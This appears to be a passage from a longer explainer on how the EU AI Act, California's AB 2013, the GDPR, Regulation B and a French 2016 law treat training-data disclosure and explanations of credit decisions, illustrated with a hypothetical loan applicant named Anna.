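Article 53 of the AI Act and California's AB 2013 deal with training data. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models that can do many kinds of task, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most content, and any use of customers' data or of text that other AI models produced. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

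AB 2013 applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content, if Californians can use them. Developers have to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. Among other things, it covers:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
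- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data
- how the developer cleaned or altered them

Both laws require developers to disclose what the data were, but neither requires them to show how the data influenced an outcome. AB 2013 comes closest by requiring a description of how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, but that description doesn't have to cover what effect the datasets had. For example, a developer could truthfully write that it added court judgments to improve answers about law, even if the model would have answered just as well without them.

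Suppose a lender used a commercial chatbot to refuse Anna a loan, and the developer's summary of its training data listed a large collection of web pages and some forums about personal finance. Anna could not tell from this whether the forums had made the model count missed payments more heavily. A stricter law that required developers to report the influence of particular documents might not help her much at present. Methods for tracing a large model's answer to those documents are too unreliable, so few people could check the reported figures. The summaries are useful in other ways, and a publisher may learn from one that a developer copied its website.

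Anna's real lender does not have to provide either summary, because a three-rule score is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI. None of the duties in the table would therefore let her find out which past customers made the penalty 3 points. Lenders in general also do not have to publish when and where they collected their records. If the hasty lender had been required to do so, somebody might have noticed that its records came from one branch during a recession.

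Article 10 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, which includes considering where the data came from and whether they suit the place and people the system is for. Regulators, but not Anna, will be able to inspect the documentation. The postponement also covers this article, so it will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

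### Whether any duty requires an interpretable model

None of these laws requires Anna's lender to use an interpretable model. Under the GDPR, the lender could keep a neural network and tell her what would have changed the result. Under Regulation B, it could use a feature attribution to choose the reasons it gives in its letter. The proposal to make interpretable models compulsory where they are equally accurate would require much more than either regulation does.

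The CFPB came nearest in a footnote to its 2022 circular, since withdrawn. It accepted that lenders might use post-hoc explanations, but wrote that they must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The difficulty remains because Regulation B still requires lenders to give the principal reasons. A lender can easily test whether a missed payment affected its network's decision, but not whether it mattered more than everything else, since attribution methods often disagree. The lender might therefore send a letter giving the wrong principal reason without anyone noticing, whereas a clerk could check a letter based on Anna's three rules in seconds.

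A French law of 2016 sets a stricter standard for public bodies. If an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone, that person can ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weight each had in their case. An office that uses a points system can answer in a few lines, while one that uses a neural network could list its parameters but would struggle to explain what any of them meant for the person asking.
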